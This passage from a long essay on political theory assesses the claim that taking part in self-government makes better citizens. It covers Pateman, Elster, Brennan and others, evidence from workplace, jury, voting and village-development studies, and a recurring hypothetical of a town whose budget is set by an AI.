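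Pateman replied that people with low incomes and little education are much more likely to be apathetic, whereas if apathy were just human nature, it should be roughly equally common in every class. She also thought Schumpeter had attacked a "classical doctrine" that never existed. Jeremy Bentham and James Mill had wanted votes for the people as protection against bad rulers. Rousseau and John Stuart Mill also wanted participation for its effects on the participants, and Pateman drew her own theory from these two and from Cole.

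Pateman found the basic mechanism in Rousseau's *Social Contract* (1762). Rousseau imagined an assembly of small farmers, none rich enough to buy another or poor enough to have to sell himself. Suppose one of them proposes to exempt his own land from a tax. The others would have to pay more, and since none of them depends on him, they vote it down. He can win only with a proposal that treats everyone alike, so he has to consider what his neighbours could accept. Pateman says this teaches him to be a public citizen as well as a private man. She adds that people who help make decisions accept them more readily and feel more strongly that they belong to the community.

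The farmer has certainly learned which proposals will pass. It is less clear whether he has come to care about his neighbours, especially since Rousseau says at one point that citizens should not communicate with each other before they vote. Under this rule, he would never hear their reasons. Pateman thinks the rule is unnecessary and that the assembly would work much the same way with discussion.

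Pateman took from Mill the idea that people need practice close to home before they can use a vote in national politics. But she complained that he often seemed to mean practice in discussion, while leaving the decisions to the educated few. From Cole she took the idea that people could practise making decisions at work. Industry also mattered to her because Rousseau's assembly depends on equality, and abolishing the permanent division between managers and workers would be a large step towards equality.

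People who take part in decisions gain the confidence and skill to take part in more of them. Pateman thought this removed the worry about political stability, because newcomers to politics would not threaten it if they had already practised taking part in decisions at work.

Her main evidence came from *The Civic Culture* (1963), in which the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba reported interviews with roughly a thousand people in each of five countries. In all five, people with a stronger sense of political efficacy were more active in politics. Efficacy was higher for local than for national affairs, and highest in the United States and Britain, which offered the most chances to take part locally. People who remembered having a say at home or at school scored higher, as did people with a say at work. The link with work was the strongest of the three and held among both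 more and less educated people. The effects seemed to add up, since people with a say both at home and at work scored higher than those with a say only at home.

Almond and Verba did not draw Pateman's conclusion from these figures, and the figures do not establish it. They come from a single round of interviews, and confident adults may remember their childhoods as more democratic than they were. The efficacy questions are also ambiguous. One asked whether respondents agreed that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". A dishwasher who agrees may lack confidence, or may be right about how little say dishwashers have. Pateman makes this point herself to show that staying out of politics can be a realistic choice. But it also weakens her case, because workers with a say in their jobs may score higher only because officials do listen to people like them.

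She also drew on *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), in which the sociologist Robert Blauner compared four American industries. Car workers on the assembly line controlled neither the pace nor the method of their work and tended to be cynical about authority. Printers had much more control and, in his account, more self-respect and more readiness to take part in their communities. Chemical workers were not craftsmen, but they looked after a continuous process in crews, largely without supervision, and they also had a strong sense of being effective. The effect of control on workers' attitudes, if there is one, apparently does not depend on having a traditional skilled trade.

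Pateman also reported evidence that fits her theory less well. In three British firms that gave employees some part in higher management, including the John Lewis Partnership, she found that most workers took little interest in it. In Yugoslavia, where elected workers' councils had formal powers in firms across the economy, many people had served on the councils, yet the ordinary worker was rather apathetic. If participation breeds participation, one would expect more enthusiasm. Pateman suggested that workers had too little say on the shop floor, where they would have trained for the higher level, and that the Communist League and the experts had a great deal of influence. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, since almost any disappointing firm will lack some condition it requires. She admitted that nobody yet had enough information about a system with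 real participation at both levels.

Pateman's argument faces a further difficulty even if all her evidence is good. If running a mill together makes people capable citizens, then governing a town is not the only way to become one. The invented town could leave its budget to the AI and let residents learn from running the bus company. Pateman would answer that the bus company is a political system too, and she does argue for self-government in every area of life. But the educative argument alone then gives people a reason to govern something, not necessarily the town.

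### Starting the loop and reversing it

A self-sustaining loop still needs something to start it, and Rousseau brought in a wise Legislator to found his state. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson, in *The Life and Times of Liberal Democracy* (1977), described the modern problem as a vicious circle. People will not participate much more until society becomes more equal and they stop thinking of themselves mainly as consumers, but neither change is likely until they participate more. He found a few weak points in the circle, such as neighbourhood campaigns that drew in previously inactive people and growing concern about the harms of economic growth. A small gain in one place might make the next easier. For the longer run he proposed a pyramid of councils, with face-to-face democracy in the neighbourhood or factory at the bottom and elected delegates at each level above.

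Benjamin Barber, an American political theorist, brought the argument back from the factory to the neighbourhood. *Strong Democracy* (1984) proposes a national network of neighbourhood assemblies, each with a few thousand citizens, and treats workplace democracy as one reform among many. His larger contribution was an account of what citizens learn. He held that politics begins where people have to act together without an independent standard for which choice is right. On this view, citizens work out political judgments by talking and listening to each other, and nobody could do it for them in advance, not even an AI that had read every resident's complaints.

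Pateman's loop can also work in reverse. *Industrial Work and Political Participation* (1996), by Edward Greenberg, Leon Grunberg and Kelley Daniel, states that if workplaces leave no room for participation, the participatory side of citizenship is "likely to atrophy".

How far it would shrink depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose 400 people regularly attend a town's meetings, and 100 stop coming when the council loses control of the budget. The meetings become duller and the remaining regulars get less practice, so another 50 stop the next year, then 25, and so on. Attendance eventually settles at about 200, half its old level. But if every 100 departures lead to another 100, nobody is left within four years. Pateman's theory does not predict which would happen. Most of her evidence also concerns people who never had much say, and they may differ from people who had a say and lost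 it.

*High Involvement Work Systems and Political Efficacy* followed a company that was introducing a scheme to involve workers more. Workers' political efficacy did not change overall, but it rose in one department, where the scheme had strong support and worked very well, and fell in another, where labour relations were bad and managers gave little support. Managers who promise participation and don't provide it may do more harm than if they had promised nothing.

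### Testing the spillover thesis

Pateman hypothesised that having a say at work makes people more capable and active in politics, which researchers call the spillover thesis. In an early direct test, *Political Efficacy at Work*, Elden (1981) studied a new factory designed around semi-autonomous groups that managed their own work. He distinguished making work more pleasant from making it more democratic, and found that more democratic work was associated with a stronger sense of political efficacy, which he took as direct support for Pateman.

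Elden's result was a correlation from a single non-union American plant. Later results were mixed. *Spillover effect of workplace democracy* (2022) reviews 19 studies, including Greenberg's comparison of worker-owned cooperatives with conventional firms. The cooperatives' members had no more political efficacy than other workers and were only slightly more active. Greenberg, Grunberg and Daniel compared wood mills and found less political participation among workers at the democratic ones. Workers with more control over their own jobs were more involved in their communities but no more likely to vote or campaign.

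By contrast, a much larger survey of more than 14,000 workers in 27 European countries found that those with more autonomy and more say at work were also more active in politics, according to the Illinois News Bureau. Chance is unlikely to explain a result from a sample that large, but the survey does not show that these working conditions caused the political activity.

Education alone could produce such a link between having a say at work and voting. Geurkink et al. (2025), in *Reinforcing the educational divide at work*, report that 89.3 per cent of Dutch university graduates vote, against 64.9 per cent of a less educated group. Suppose there are 100 graduates and 100 other workers, who vote at rounded rates of 90 and 65 per cent. Suppose also that 80 of the graduates but only 20 of the others have a say at work, and that having a say has no effect on voting. Among the 100 people with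 a say, 72 graduates and 13 others vote, or 85 per cent. Among the 100 without one, 18 graduates and 52 others vote, or 70 per cent. A survey would show a 15-point gap in voting due entirely to education.

Researchers can remove this gap by comparing graduates with graduates, and the Swedish political scientist Per Adman criticises Elden for omitting such controls. But surveys seldom measure everything that matters. Talkative people who like running things may volunteer to chair meetings at work and also join a political party. Political activity can also affect work, as when a woman learns to speak in public at her party branch and her employer then asks her to lead a team. In a cross-sectional study, which questions people only once, both patterns would make the effect of work look bigger than it is.

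Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, used a nationally representative Swedish panel, which questioned the same people twice, and found no effect of workplace experience on political participation. He describes the method in a summary of his earlier dissertation, *Unemployment, workplace democracy and political participation*. Interviewers questioned a sample of Swedes aged 16 to 80 in 1997, a postal survey followed in 1999, and 1,054 people took part in both. Adman asked how much control people had over their own jobs, and whether they joined in decisions at meetings, chaired or planned meetings, and gave presentations. He then checked whether people with more of this experience were more politically active in 1999 than others who had been equally active in 1997.

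Adman found that people who took part in meetings were more politically active in a single survey, but the effect was no longer significant once he took earlier political activity into account. Control over one's own job made no substantial difference in either analysis. He concluded that self-selection and the influence of political activity on workplace participation had inflated the earlier estimates.

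His result counts heavily against the hope that democratic workplaces would, by themselves, bring about a more participatory society. It is weaker evidence that work has no effect. Adman notes that two years may be too short, and that he could not study participation in company-level decisions, which Pateman would expect to matter most. The method may also miss earlier effects. A man who has chaired meetings since 1980 may have learned all he was going to learn by 1997, and a comparison that starts from his activity in that year will not attribute that learning to the meetings.

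Jirjahn and Le (2022), in *Political Spillovers of Workplace Democracy in Germany*, got a more encouraging result from another panel. German employees can elect a works council, which has a right to information on some matters and a veto on others. Jirjahn and Le compared each worker with the same worker at other times, so lasting traits such as talkativeness cannot produce the result. Men, but not women, took more interest in politics when their firm had a council, even if they did not sit on it. Jirjahn and Le suggest that women's larger share of family work leaves them less time for politics. They measured interest in politics rather than political activity, so their finding and Adman's could both be right.

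People with bad jobs sometimes participate in politics too. *The Political Consequences of Work* (Selenko, Schilbach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 studies and found more political participation among people with skilled, autonomous jobs, but also among people with grievances such as job insecurity. Only 21 per cent of the studies followed people over time. A worker who joins a protest because she may lose her job has not had the kind of training Pateman describes, though she may get some of it at the protest.

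### Twenty minutes a week

An experiment can deal with self-selection by randomly assigning who gets a say. Wu and Paluck (2020), in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*, ran such an experiment at a textile factory in China with 65 sewing groups and 1,752 workers, nearly all of them women. The groups normally began the day with a 20-minute lecture from the supervisor. They randomly chose some groups to hold a different meeting once a week for six weeks. In these meetings, a research assistant invited the workers to talk about problems and ideas, the supervisor kept quiet, and each worker announced her own production goal. In the other groups, an assistant silently watched the usual lecture.

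Four weeks after the last meeting, the workers answered questions on a six-point scale. Those who had held the new meetings agreed less with statements in favour of obeying authority (3.87 against 4.23) and were less inclined to believe that people get what they deserve (3.86 against 4.10). They also reported more interest in politics (4.06 against 3.80) and taking a slightly greater part in family and social decisions. Wu and Paluck repeated the experiment with 172 administrative staff at an American university, where the supervisors ran the meetings themselves. Two weeks afterwards, deference to authority and belief in a just world were again lower, though the evidence was weaker.

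Because the meetings were randomly assigned, neither education nor interest in politics can easily explain the differences. The result restores part of the support that the educative argument lost with Adman's panel study. Even a weekly conversation can change how people think about authority well beyond the workplace, at least for a few weeks.

Pateman's theory needs more than that. Workers reported their own behaviour, and one of the questions about politics was how often they followed political news, which takes much less involvement than standing for office. In the factory, the research team that had run the meetings also collected the answers. Workers whom the assistants had encouraged to say whatever was on their minds may only have been franker about views they already held. The American study did not measure participation outside work. A citizen who defers less may be harder to fool,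 but neither experiment tested whether the workers knew more about public affairs or judged them better.

The workers also gained little power beyond setting their own goals, because the rest of the factory's hierarchy stayed as it was. They still came away with a better opinion of management, and were more likely to say that it cared about and respected them. That fits Pateman's claim that people accept decisions more readily when they have taken part. It also means that those in charge can earn goodwill by listening while keeping the decisions for themselves. If an AI-run town held hearings like this every week, its residents might become more sceptical of authority in general but fonder of the system that governs them.

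## Philosophical objections and replies since the 1980s

In the 1980s, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued that people gain from taking part in politics only while they are trying to achieve something else. If he is right, a town that lets an AI set its budget could not keep its residents in practice by holding weekly hearings whose main purpose is to improve them.

### Education as a by-product

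In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discussed states that are "essentially by-products", meaning that people can reach them only while aiming at something else. Sleep is an example, because an insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep usually stays awake. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), he used this idea to criticize theorists "from John Stuart Mill to Carole Pateman", who in his reading held that the main point of politics is its effect on the participants. He accepted that political work can be deeply satisfying, but only for people who have a serious purpose beyond the satisfaction.

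Elster's best example is Chartism, the British workers' movement of the 1830s and 1840s that demanded the vote for all men. In 1980 an interviewer asked the historian E. P. Thompson whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact. Thompson answered that this wasn't really the point, and that "Chartism was terribly good for the Chartists" although they never got their Charter. Elster replies that no Chartist would have said so. The Chartists gained self-respect from campaigning in earnest, which they did because they thought they might win.

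Fung (2007), in *Democratic Theory and Political Science*, uses a story from the philosopher Henry Richardson that shows how such a change might happen. A politician who cares only about re-election campaigns on homelessness because it could win him votes. During the campaign he meets homeless families and starts to care what happens to them, and after he wins he sometimes backs policies that help them even though they lose him votes. A visit to a shelter arranged to improve his character would probably have changed him less.

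Elster accepts that an observer may praise an institution's educative effects afterwards, as Tocqueville did in America, but he objects when the people designing the institution offer those effects as their public reason for it. *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries* applies this objection to Tocqueville's remark that juries certainly benefit the jurors, whatever they do for the litigants. Elster says that nobody can use the remark publicly to defend the jury system, even if it is true. If a judge told jurors that they were there for their own improvement and that the verdict hardly mattered, they would judge the case carelessly.

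But the judge could tell the jurors that the verdict matters a great deal and that most jurors also learn something. The political theorists Joseph Chan and David Miller made roughly this reply to Elster in 1991. *On Behalf of "the Participation of the People"* (De-Shalit 1997) reports that they distinguish people who are already taking part in politics from people who are deciding what institutions to have. Those already taking part want some result, such as a lower tax, but for those choosing between constitutions "it would be relevant to cite psychological by-products" of each option.

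Parents who pay for a football pitch because exercise is good for children are in a similar position. The children play to win, and they may know why the pitch is there without that spoiling the game. Similarly, a woman might vote in a referendum to set up a town meeting because she thinks it would make her neighbours more capable, then go to the first meeting to stop a car park from being built. Her reason for wanting the institution differs from her motive for attending, and she can state both in public without contradicting herself. This seems to answer Elster's charge of incoherence completely.

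Elster probably also exaggerates how much of the benefit has to be a by-product. His examples mostly concern satisfaction and self-respect, which do tend to vanish when people pursue them directly, but people can learn skills deliberately. Adults learn Spanish by taking lessons, and pilots practise engine failures in a simulator. Residents could presumably learn to read a budget through deliberate study too. Public spirit may be closer to self-respect, since it is hard to imagine a class that successfully teaches people to care about their neighbours.

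Chan and Miller's reply, though, works only if the people taking part still have something to decide. Suppose the town brings back its seven councillors purely for training. They argue about library hours for a month and take a vote, but the AI's budget goes into effect whatever they decide. The designer still has a good reason for the council, but that reason does not motivate the councillors to work hard on library hours. If Mill and Elster are right about motives, the council may well fail to train them.

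The town might respond by giving the council real power over something, perhaps the parks, so that its votes count. But a conscientious councillor wants the best plan for the parks, and the AI can give her a better one than she could write. The more she cares, the more reason she has to copy its answer, and then she gets no practice. Chess players avoid this problem. Elster uses chess to show that a player has to try to win. People still try to win, although computers play far better, because the rules forbid the computer's help and winning means beating the other player. A parks plan, by contrast, doesn't serve residents any better if the councillors work it out unaided.

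There are at least two replies to this objection. Some choices, such as whether to build a swimming pool or lower taxes, have no correct answer for the AI to supply, so residents who have to make them still have a reason to think. Residents might also practise because they expect to need the skill. Volunteer firefighters take drills seriously because they know that a building will eventually burn. Residents could take practice on a council just as seriously if they believed that the AI might fail, although five years of good budgets would make this harder to believe.

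In 1997, De-Shalit imagined a computer rather like the town's, which weighs each side's arguments, works out how each could answer the other, and eventually reaches the best decisions. He thought people would still resent it because they value taking part themselves. He may be right, but his claim is about what people want, and it could be true even if participation taught them nothing.

### Cheaper ways to learn

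Even if participation develops people, it may not be a sensible way to develop them. The American philosopher Richard Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, holds that when a democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. By that standard, the educative argument must show not only that running a council makes councillors wiser, but also that it compares well with whatever else the town could have done with the same time and money.

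Political participation may compare badly with other ways of educating citizens. Suppose an AI replaced a town council whose budgets wasted $200,000 a year compared with the AI's, and about fifty people a year had learned something from the council's budgeting. If education were the only benefit, the town would have been paying $4,000 a year for each of them. That money could pay for many civics lessons, or for a football league whose members elect the committee and argue about the fees.

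Fung, whose work includes sympathetic studies of participatory institutions, proposes almost the same test, so supporters of participation can't dismiss the comparison as hostile. He says a conception of democracy passes only if the institutions it recommends realise its own values better than any other feasible arrangement, across a wide range of problems. A democrat who values citizens' development therefore has to look at other ways of developing them. But the test applies to all of an institution's consequences together. A council might provide passable budgets, some education and some protection against bad officials, whereas the football league provides only the education.

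The best answer to the objection is that the substitutes teach something different from political participation. In *Democracy and Association* (2001), the political theorist Mark Warren argued that associations vary greatly in what they do for their members, and that much depends on how easily a member can leave. A singer who dislikes the choir's new repertoire can join another choir. The singers who stay mostly agree with one another and haven't had to work out a compromise. Residents who dislike a property tax can escape it only by moving, so they have more reason to stay and argue. School pupils can't leave either, but their teacher settles the important questions.

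The substitution objection seems strong for knowledge and organising skill but weaker for judgment. A football league can teach people to chair a meeting or get thirty volunteers to turn up, and a good course can teach them where the town's money goes. Neither offers much practice in reaching decisions that bind people who disagree and can't leave. Democratic workplaces offer some, since changing jobs is hard, which is one reason Pateman emphasised them so much. Finding out how much of civic capacity these substitutes leave untaught would take evidence, which Arneson's standard does not provide.

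On Tocqueville's view, substitutes for political participation, such as clubs, may themselves depend on politics. He thought Americans learned how to associate in political causes and then used the skill to found all sorts of other societies. If he was right, a town that gave up politics but kept its clubs might have fewer people who knew how to run them a generation later. This causal claim is a guess, and the influence could equally run from clubs to politics.

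Clubs do have one clear advantage, since a badly run choir hurts hardly anyone outside it. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, stresses that a vote is a share of power over other people, and he thinks those people have a right to its competent use. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that the defendants have no duty to accept these verdicts, even if the same jurors decided other cases well. Presumably the defendants would have no such duty even if the jurors had learned a lot. Brennan extends the principle from juries to voters and concludes that universal suffrage is unjust, though he grants that restricting the vote might also be unjust, but less so.

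Brennan compares being governed by incompetent voters to being forced to undergo surgery by an incompetent surgeon. Yet hospitals let trainee surgeons operate on real patients, because nobody learns surgery just by watching, and they keep an experienced surgeon in the room. Tocqueville's jurors learned under a judge in much the same way. A town could let its council set the budget while the AI watched for disasters, such as a plan that would leave the town unable to pay its staff. That should answer some of Brennan's complaint, but not all of it, because patients usually agree to the trainee, and because a supervisor who steps in too often deprives the learner of practice.

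### Whether politics makes people worse

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan goes further and argues that political participation tends to corrupt people. He sorts citizens into three simplified types. "Hobbits" know and care little about politics, "hooligans" follow it as fans follow a team, and "vulcans" weigh evidence without much attachment to a side. Mill hoped that taking part would turn hobbits into something like vulcans, but Brennan expects it to turn most of them into hooligans. He also thinks politics gives people a reason to be hostile to each other, since its decisions bind everybody and a neighbour who votes the other way is helping to impose a decision they oppose.

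This is a problem for the reply to the substitution objection. A council can teach things that a choir can't because its members and their neighbours have no choice but to deal with each other, and that lack of choice also makes them angry.

Elster, who favours public debate, has similar worries about groups. He cites the psychologist Irving Janis on "group-think", in which members reinforce one another's mistakes, and says that the American town sometimes served as "the springboard for witch hunts". He also doubts that having to argue in terms of the common good makes people less selfish. There are usually several ways to serve the common good, each of which gives some group an extra benefit, and that group may come to believe sincerely that the one that favours it is best. Rousseau's farmer could propose a tax exemption for all hillside land, on the ground that hillsides erode. If his own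 land is on a hill, he may have learned to argue well, and even to believe his own argument, without caring any more about his neighbours.

The political scientist Diana Mutz identified a different problem from American survey data in *Hearing the Other Side* (2006). As Fung summarises it, people in more diverse social surroundings tend to engage less in politics. Mutz offers two explanations: people with friends on both sides become less sure of their own views, and they hold back to avoid offending anyone. The same people tend to be more tolerant and better able to give reasons for views they reject. Proponents of the educative argument expect participation to produce citizens who are both active and fair-minded, but in Mutz's data people with more of one quality tended to have less of the other.

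Brennan claims that politics makes people hostile. Mutz's finding that people who hear the other side take part less does not establish this, because it concerns who participates, not how participation affects them. Her evidence is also largely correlational, and keen activists may choose like-minded friends. But if both are right, the people who attend a public hearing are disproportionately those who have heard little from their opponents, and attending makes them more hostile.

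Warren's *Democratic Theory and Self-Transformation* (1992) probably contains the best reply to Brennan, though it appeared more than twenty years earlier. Warren was sympathetic to the assumption that democratic experience makes people more tolerant, knowledgeable and public-spirited, but he thought radical democrats had stated it far too broadly, because some interests are much more open to change through discussion than others.

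On Warren's approach, one should expect participation to change people for the better more often when they want something they can only have together, or are unsure what they want, than when they compete for something only one side can have. If two villages both want the county's only new hospital, each can win only if the other loses, and a long public argument may leave them on worse terms than a coin toss would have. But if both want a clean river, neither can have it alone, and farmers and anglers who meet to discuss the run-off from the fields may find out what the other side would accept. A parent who isn't sure what kind of school her daughter needs might discover her own view by talking to other parents.

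The effects of deliberation depend on the setting as well as the issue. According to Fung, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that deliberation can push participants towards extremes, while James Fishkin and his colleagues found no strong tendency of that kind in their own forums. Fishkin's participants had moderators and balanced briefing papers. Bächtiger and Beste conclude that citizens and politicians can deliberate when the institutions are appropriate. Randomised experiments have since tested some of these effects directly.

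Fung points out a drawback of this defence, which is that we can learn little from findings in carefully protected forums about ordinary participation, where people may have three minutes each at a microphone. A defender who counts only the good kind of participation also risks making the theory impossible to refute, which was already a problem with Pateman's treatment of Yugoslavia. Warren's version is less open to this objection, so long as its defenders say in advance which issues will make people behave badly.

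His distinction raises a problem for a town that wants to divide the work with an AI. The obvious division gives the AI the questions with better and worse answers, such as how to keep the river clean cheaply, and leaves the residents to choose between competing wants. Many of those choices will resemble the fight over the hospital, so the residents would keep the kind of politics least likely to improve them.

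### A democracy that asks less of citizens

The political theorist Phil Parvin thinks democrats should stop relying on mass participation altogether. In 2018, he argued that participation in countries such as Britain and the United States is low and increasingly concentrated among the better off. Britain's Labour and Conservative parties together had about 940,000 members, roughly two million fewer than in the 1950s. Professional lobby groups, which don't need active members, had taken over much of the work of parties and unions. Reforms meant to bring people back, such as electronic petitions, had mainly attracted more middle-class people. More opportunities to participate would therefore tend to give more influence to people who already had it.

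Parvin concludes that democracies should require less of their citizens. He wants representative institutions that produce fair results even when most people stay out of politics, with help from bodies such as mini-publics, small groups of citizens who meet to deliberate on an issue. Elster had shared part of this worry, warning that demanding forms of participation might create "a self-elected elite" who wanted power more than they cared about the issues. Fung, however, cites research on participatory schemes in which disadvantaged people were overrepresented. But such schemes seem to need careful design, and Parvin is objecting to what usually happens.

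Parvin agrees that taking part can educate people. He thinks unions and local associations used to give poorer citizens political knowledge and practice in reasoning with others, and that many lost both the wish and the ability to participate when those bodies declined. This reverses the process Pateman described, in which participating makes people more willing and able to participate. Parvin's proposal makes the rest of the system depend less on these citizens having that wish and ability, but it would not by itself give most of them a new place to learn.

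Mini-publics could educate only some citizens, and the share depends heavily on the size of the population. Suppose a country with 50 million adults holds 500 assemblies of 100 people each year, which makes 50,000 places. If nobody serves twice and people remain eligible for fifty years, 2.5 million people would serve over that period, or one adult in twenty. On the same assumptions, a town with 15,000 adults that holds two assemblies of fifty people each year would reach one in three. The educative case for mini-publics is therefore much stronger in a town than in a nation, unless members pass on what they learn.

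### Which premises the objections affect

The corruption objection counts against premise 1, that taking part develops civic capacity. Warren's reply saves the premise by narrowing it to certain issues and settings, so anyone who relies on it has to say which kind of participation they mean. The substitution objection counts against premise 3, that nothing else develops civic capacity as well, and is compatible with premise 1. Brennan's competence principle gives people who suffer from bad decisions a strong reason against the conclusion, though it challenges none of the premises. Parvin's argument implies that acting on the conclusion would probably help only a limited number of people.

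Elster's objection depends on who makes the decisions. If citizens do, he can accept all three premises and object only to what people may say in public when they set up an institution. If an AI does, the same psychology counts against premise 1, because people who are only practising may not learn much. None of these critics needs to deny premise 2, that civic capacity is valuable. Brennan relies on something close to it, since reserving the vote for competent people would have little point if their competence did not matter.

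## Experiments on what taking part does to people

In 1999 the American political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who had closely studied a Vermont town meeting, published the essay *On the Idea That Participation Makes Better Citizens*. She believed the idea because it fitted her own experience, but she admitted that she could not prove it and thought that nobody else could yet either. She suspected that changes in character are too slow and subtle for surveys to catch. *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (Gastil, Deess and colleagues, 2008) reports that Pateman had been more pessimistic, concluding in 1989 that researchers might never find out whether the hypothesis was true.

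The main obstacle is self-selection, because capable and interested people are more likely to take part, as in the workplace studies. In 2020 a group of researchers and the Finnish city of Turku set up an online citizens' panel on traffic in the city centre. They invited a random sample of 12,000 residents and offered 50 euros to anyone who took part. Värttö, Jäske and colleagues report in *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public* that 171 people took part and that they were better educated than the general public.

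Suppose that 1,200 of the 12,000 people invited were already keen on local politics and that one in ten of them accepted, while only one in 200 of the other 10,800 did. The panel would then have 120 keen members and 54 others, so about 69 per cent of its members would be keen, compared with 10 per cent of the people invited. Anyone who later compared the panel with the rest of the city would think it had taught its members a great deal about citizenship, even if they had learned nothing.

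Following the same people over time, as Adman did, helps only partly, because someone may join a citizens' panel when their interest in politics is already growing. Since Mansbridge wrote, researchers have found several ways to select at random who takes part, or at least who is encouraged to.

### Jurors who deliberate and jurors who go home

Courts pick jurors partly by chance, but some people get out of serving, so comparing jurors with everybody else would be unfair. In *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room*, Gastil, Deess and Weiser (2002) instead compared jurors with other jurors, using the voting records of 794 people who had sat in 110 criminal trials in Thurston County, Washington, between 1994 and 1996. Some had deliberated and reached a verdict. Others had served as alternates, who hear the evidence but do not join the discussion, or had sat in trials that ended early or on juries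 that could not agree. Jurors have almost no control over whether they are alternates or whether the defendant pleads guilty during the trial. After adjusting for how often people had voted before, Gastil and colleagues found that turnout in later elections was about 10 percentage points higher among jurors who had reached a verdict than among the others.

Their second study covered 13,237 jurors in eight American counties, usually with five years of voting records before and after the trial. This time Gastil and colleagues compared jurors with people whose trials had collapsed after they were seated. Among people who had previously voted in fewer than half of elections, sitting on a criminal jury that reached a verdict raised later turnout by 4.3 points. Sitting on one that deadlocked raised it by 6.8 points, and each extra charge against the defendant added another 1.3. They found no effect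 on people who already voted regularly or on jurors in civil cases, although Tocqueville had thought civil cases taught jurors more.

A rise of four points means that a juror would cast about one extra ballot in every 25 elections. The 4.3-point estimate is also shaky, because it passes only a lenient statistical test and comes from a subgroup of about 1,400 people. Gastil and colleagues kept the statistics manageable by leaving out jurors who had never voted before, who arguably had the most to gain.

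The first study counted deadlocked juries as failures, on the theory that people gain confidence from finishing a job. But in the second, jurors who deadlocked seem to have gained at least as much as those who reached a verdict. Gastil and colleagues suggest that the discussion itself produced the gains. Deadlocked juries talked for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for the others, and were much more likely to ask the judge for help.

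If so, alternates should provide a good test, because they sat through the same trials but did not join the discussion. The test is inconclusive, though, because the estimated rise for alternates is 2.2 points with a standard error of about 4. The true effect could easily be zero, or as large as the effect on jurors who deliberated.

Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, re-examined the civil cases to see whether the average hid an effect in some kinds of jury. They found that civil jurors did vote more afterwards if their jury had twelve members or had to be unanimous. (Many American states allow smaller civil juries and majority verdicts.) The result is plausible, because earlier research suggests that unanimous juries discuss the facts more thoroughly and draw out members who disagree. But dividing a data set in several ways after finding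 no overall effect will probably produce a few effects by chance.

Hans and colleagues also mention that voting rises about as much after criminal jury service as it does after a year in student government or a civics class. This is a problem for the educative argument, which depends on the claim that nothing else develops civic capacity as well as self-government does. Judged by turnout alone, a school course apparently works about as well as serving on a criminal jury, and schools can teach every pupil.

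### Paying people to vote

Researchers cannot force a random half of the population to vote, but they can offer a random half of a group money to vote, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. During the 2007 provincial election in Quebec, Milner, Loewen and Hicks recruited college students who were old enough to vote for the first time. They paid one group to complete surveys before and after the election, while the other group had to complete the surveys and vote to be paid. One might expect students who knew they would vote to start reading about the parties.

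The Wilson Quarterly (2009) reports that the students who had to vote did not differ significantly from the other group and did not discuss politics more often, though they may have followed the news slightly more. Similarly, the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government finds little evidence in research on countries with compulsory voting that the law makes people better informed.

The Quebec experiment was small, though, with 121 students according to *Compulsory Voting and Voter Knowledge* (2008), a post by Loewen himself on A Shrewdness of Apes. With about 60 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is around half a standard deviation or larger. An effect of that size is a lot to expect from $25, since the average student who had to vote would need to know more than roughly 69 per cent of the students who didn't have to.

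The American political scientist Victoria Shineman got a different result in San Francisco. Before the city's 2011 election, she gave a random half of her participants registration forms, reminders and a $25 payment card that would work only if official records showed they had voted. *A Critical Test of Habitual Voting and Residual Mobilization* (Shineman 2013) reports that 84.7 per cent of this group voted, compared with 51.4 per cent of the others, and that 349 people completed both surveys. *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (Shineman 2016) reports that the mobilised group also learned more about what was on the ballot. Their sense of political efficacy and their trust in the city government rose too, but they felt no stronger duty to vote.

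The size of the Quebec sample may explain the disagreement, but the ballots also differed. A Quebec student could pick a party she already liked. San Franciscans faced eight propositions and three contests without party labels, and someone who had promised to vote may have felt foolish guessing on all of them. If this is right, people learn more from voting when they cannot fill in the ballot from habit.

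Both experiments changed whether people voted, but everyone kept the right to vote, so neither directly tests Mill's claim that people think harder when they have a say. A direct test would have to include people with no say at all.

Shineman also checked who voted in the presidential election a year later. By then the difference had disappeared, and turnout was 62.5 per cent among the people she had mobilised and 63.0 per cent among the rest. She concludes that voting once did not create a habit, but her sample was so small that the margin of error on the difference is about ten points either way. If a fifth of the extra voters in 2011 had formed a lasting habit, turnout in the mobilised group would have risen by less than seven points, which she could easily have missed.

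Larger studies do find that voting once makes people more likely to vote again. Shineman describes one by Marc Meredith, who compared Americans who turned 18 just before the 2000 presidential election, and so could vote in it, with those who turned 18 just after. But the first vote may have this effect without teaching people much, because someone who has voted is already registered and knows where the polling station is, and the parties are more likely to contact her next time.

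Shineman also gave a random half of her participants easy access to neutral information about the candidates and propositions. In 2012 their turnout was 69.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for the others. It is hard to tell why, because the information had also raised turnout in 2011. But a cheap guide to the ballot seems to have had a more lasting effect on turnout than paying people to vote.

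### Villages that ran their own projects

GoBifo, a project in Sierra Leone whose name means "move forward" in Krio, required far more of people than the few minutes it takes to vote. From about 2005 it gave villages grants of around $4,700 each, or roughly $100 per household, to spend on projects they chose. Facilitators spent about six months with each village over several years. They helped residents set up a development committee, agree on a plan and manage the money, and they insisted that women and young people take part.

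The economists Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel studied 236 villages, half of which had been chosen at random to join the project. The chosen villages had real money to spend, years of practice, and help when they got stuck. If people learn self-government by doing it, the people in these villages should have learned it.

*Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) reported that GoBifo villages had better public facilities and more economic activity than the others. But it found no lasting change in how villages made decisions, how well people worked together or how much say women and young people had.

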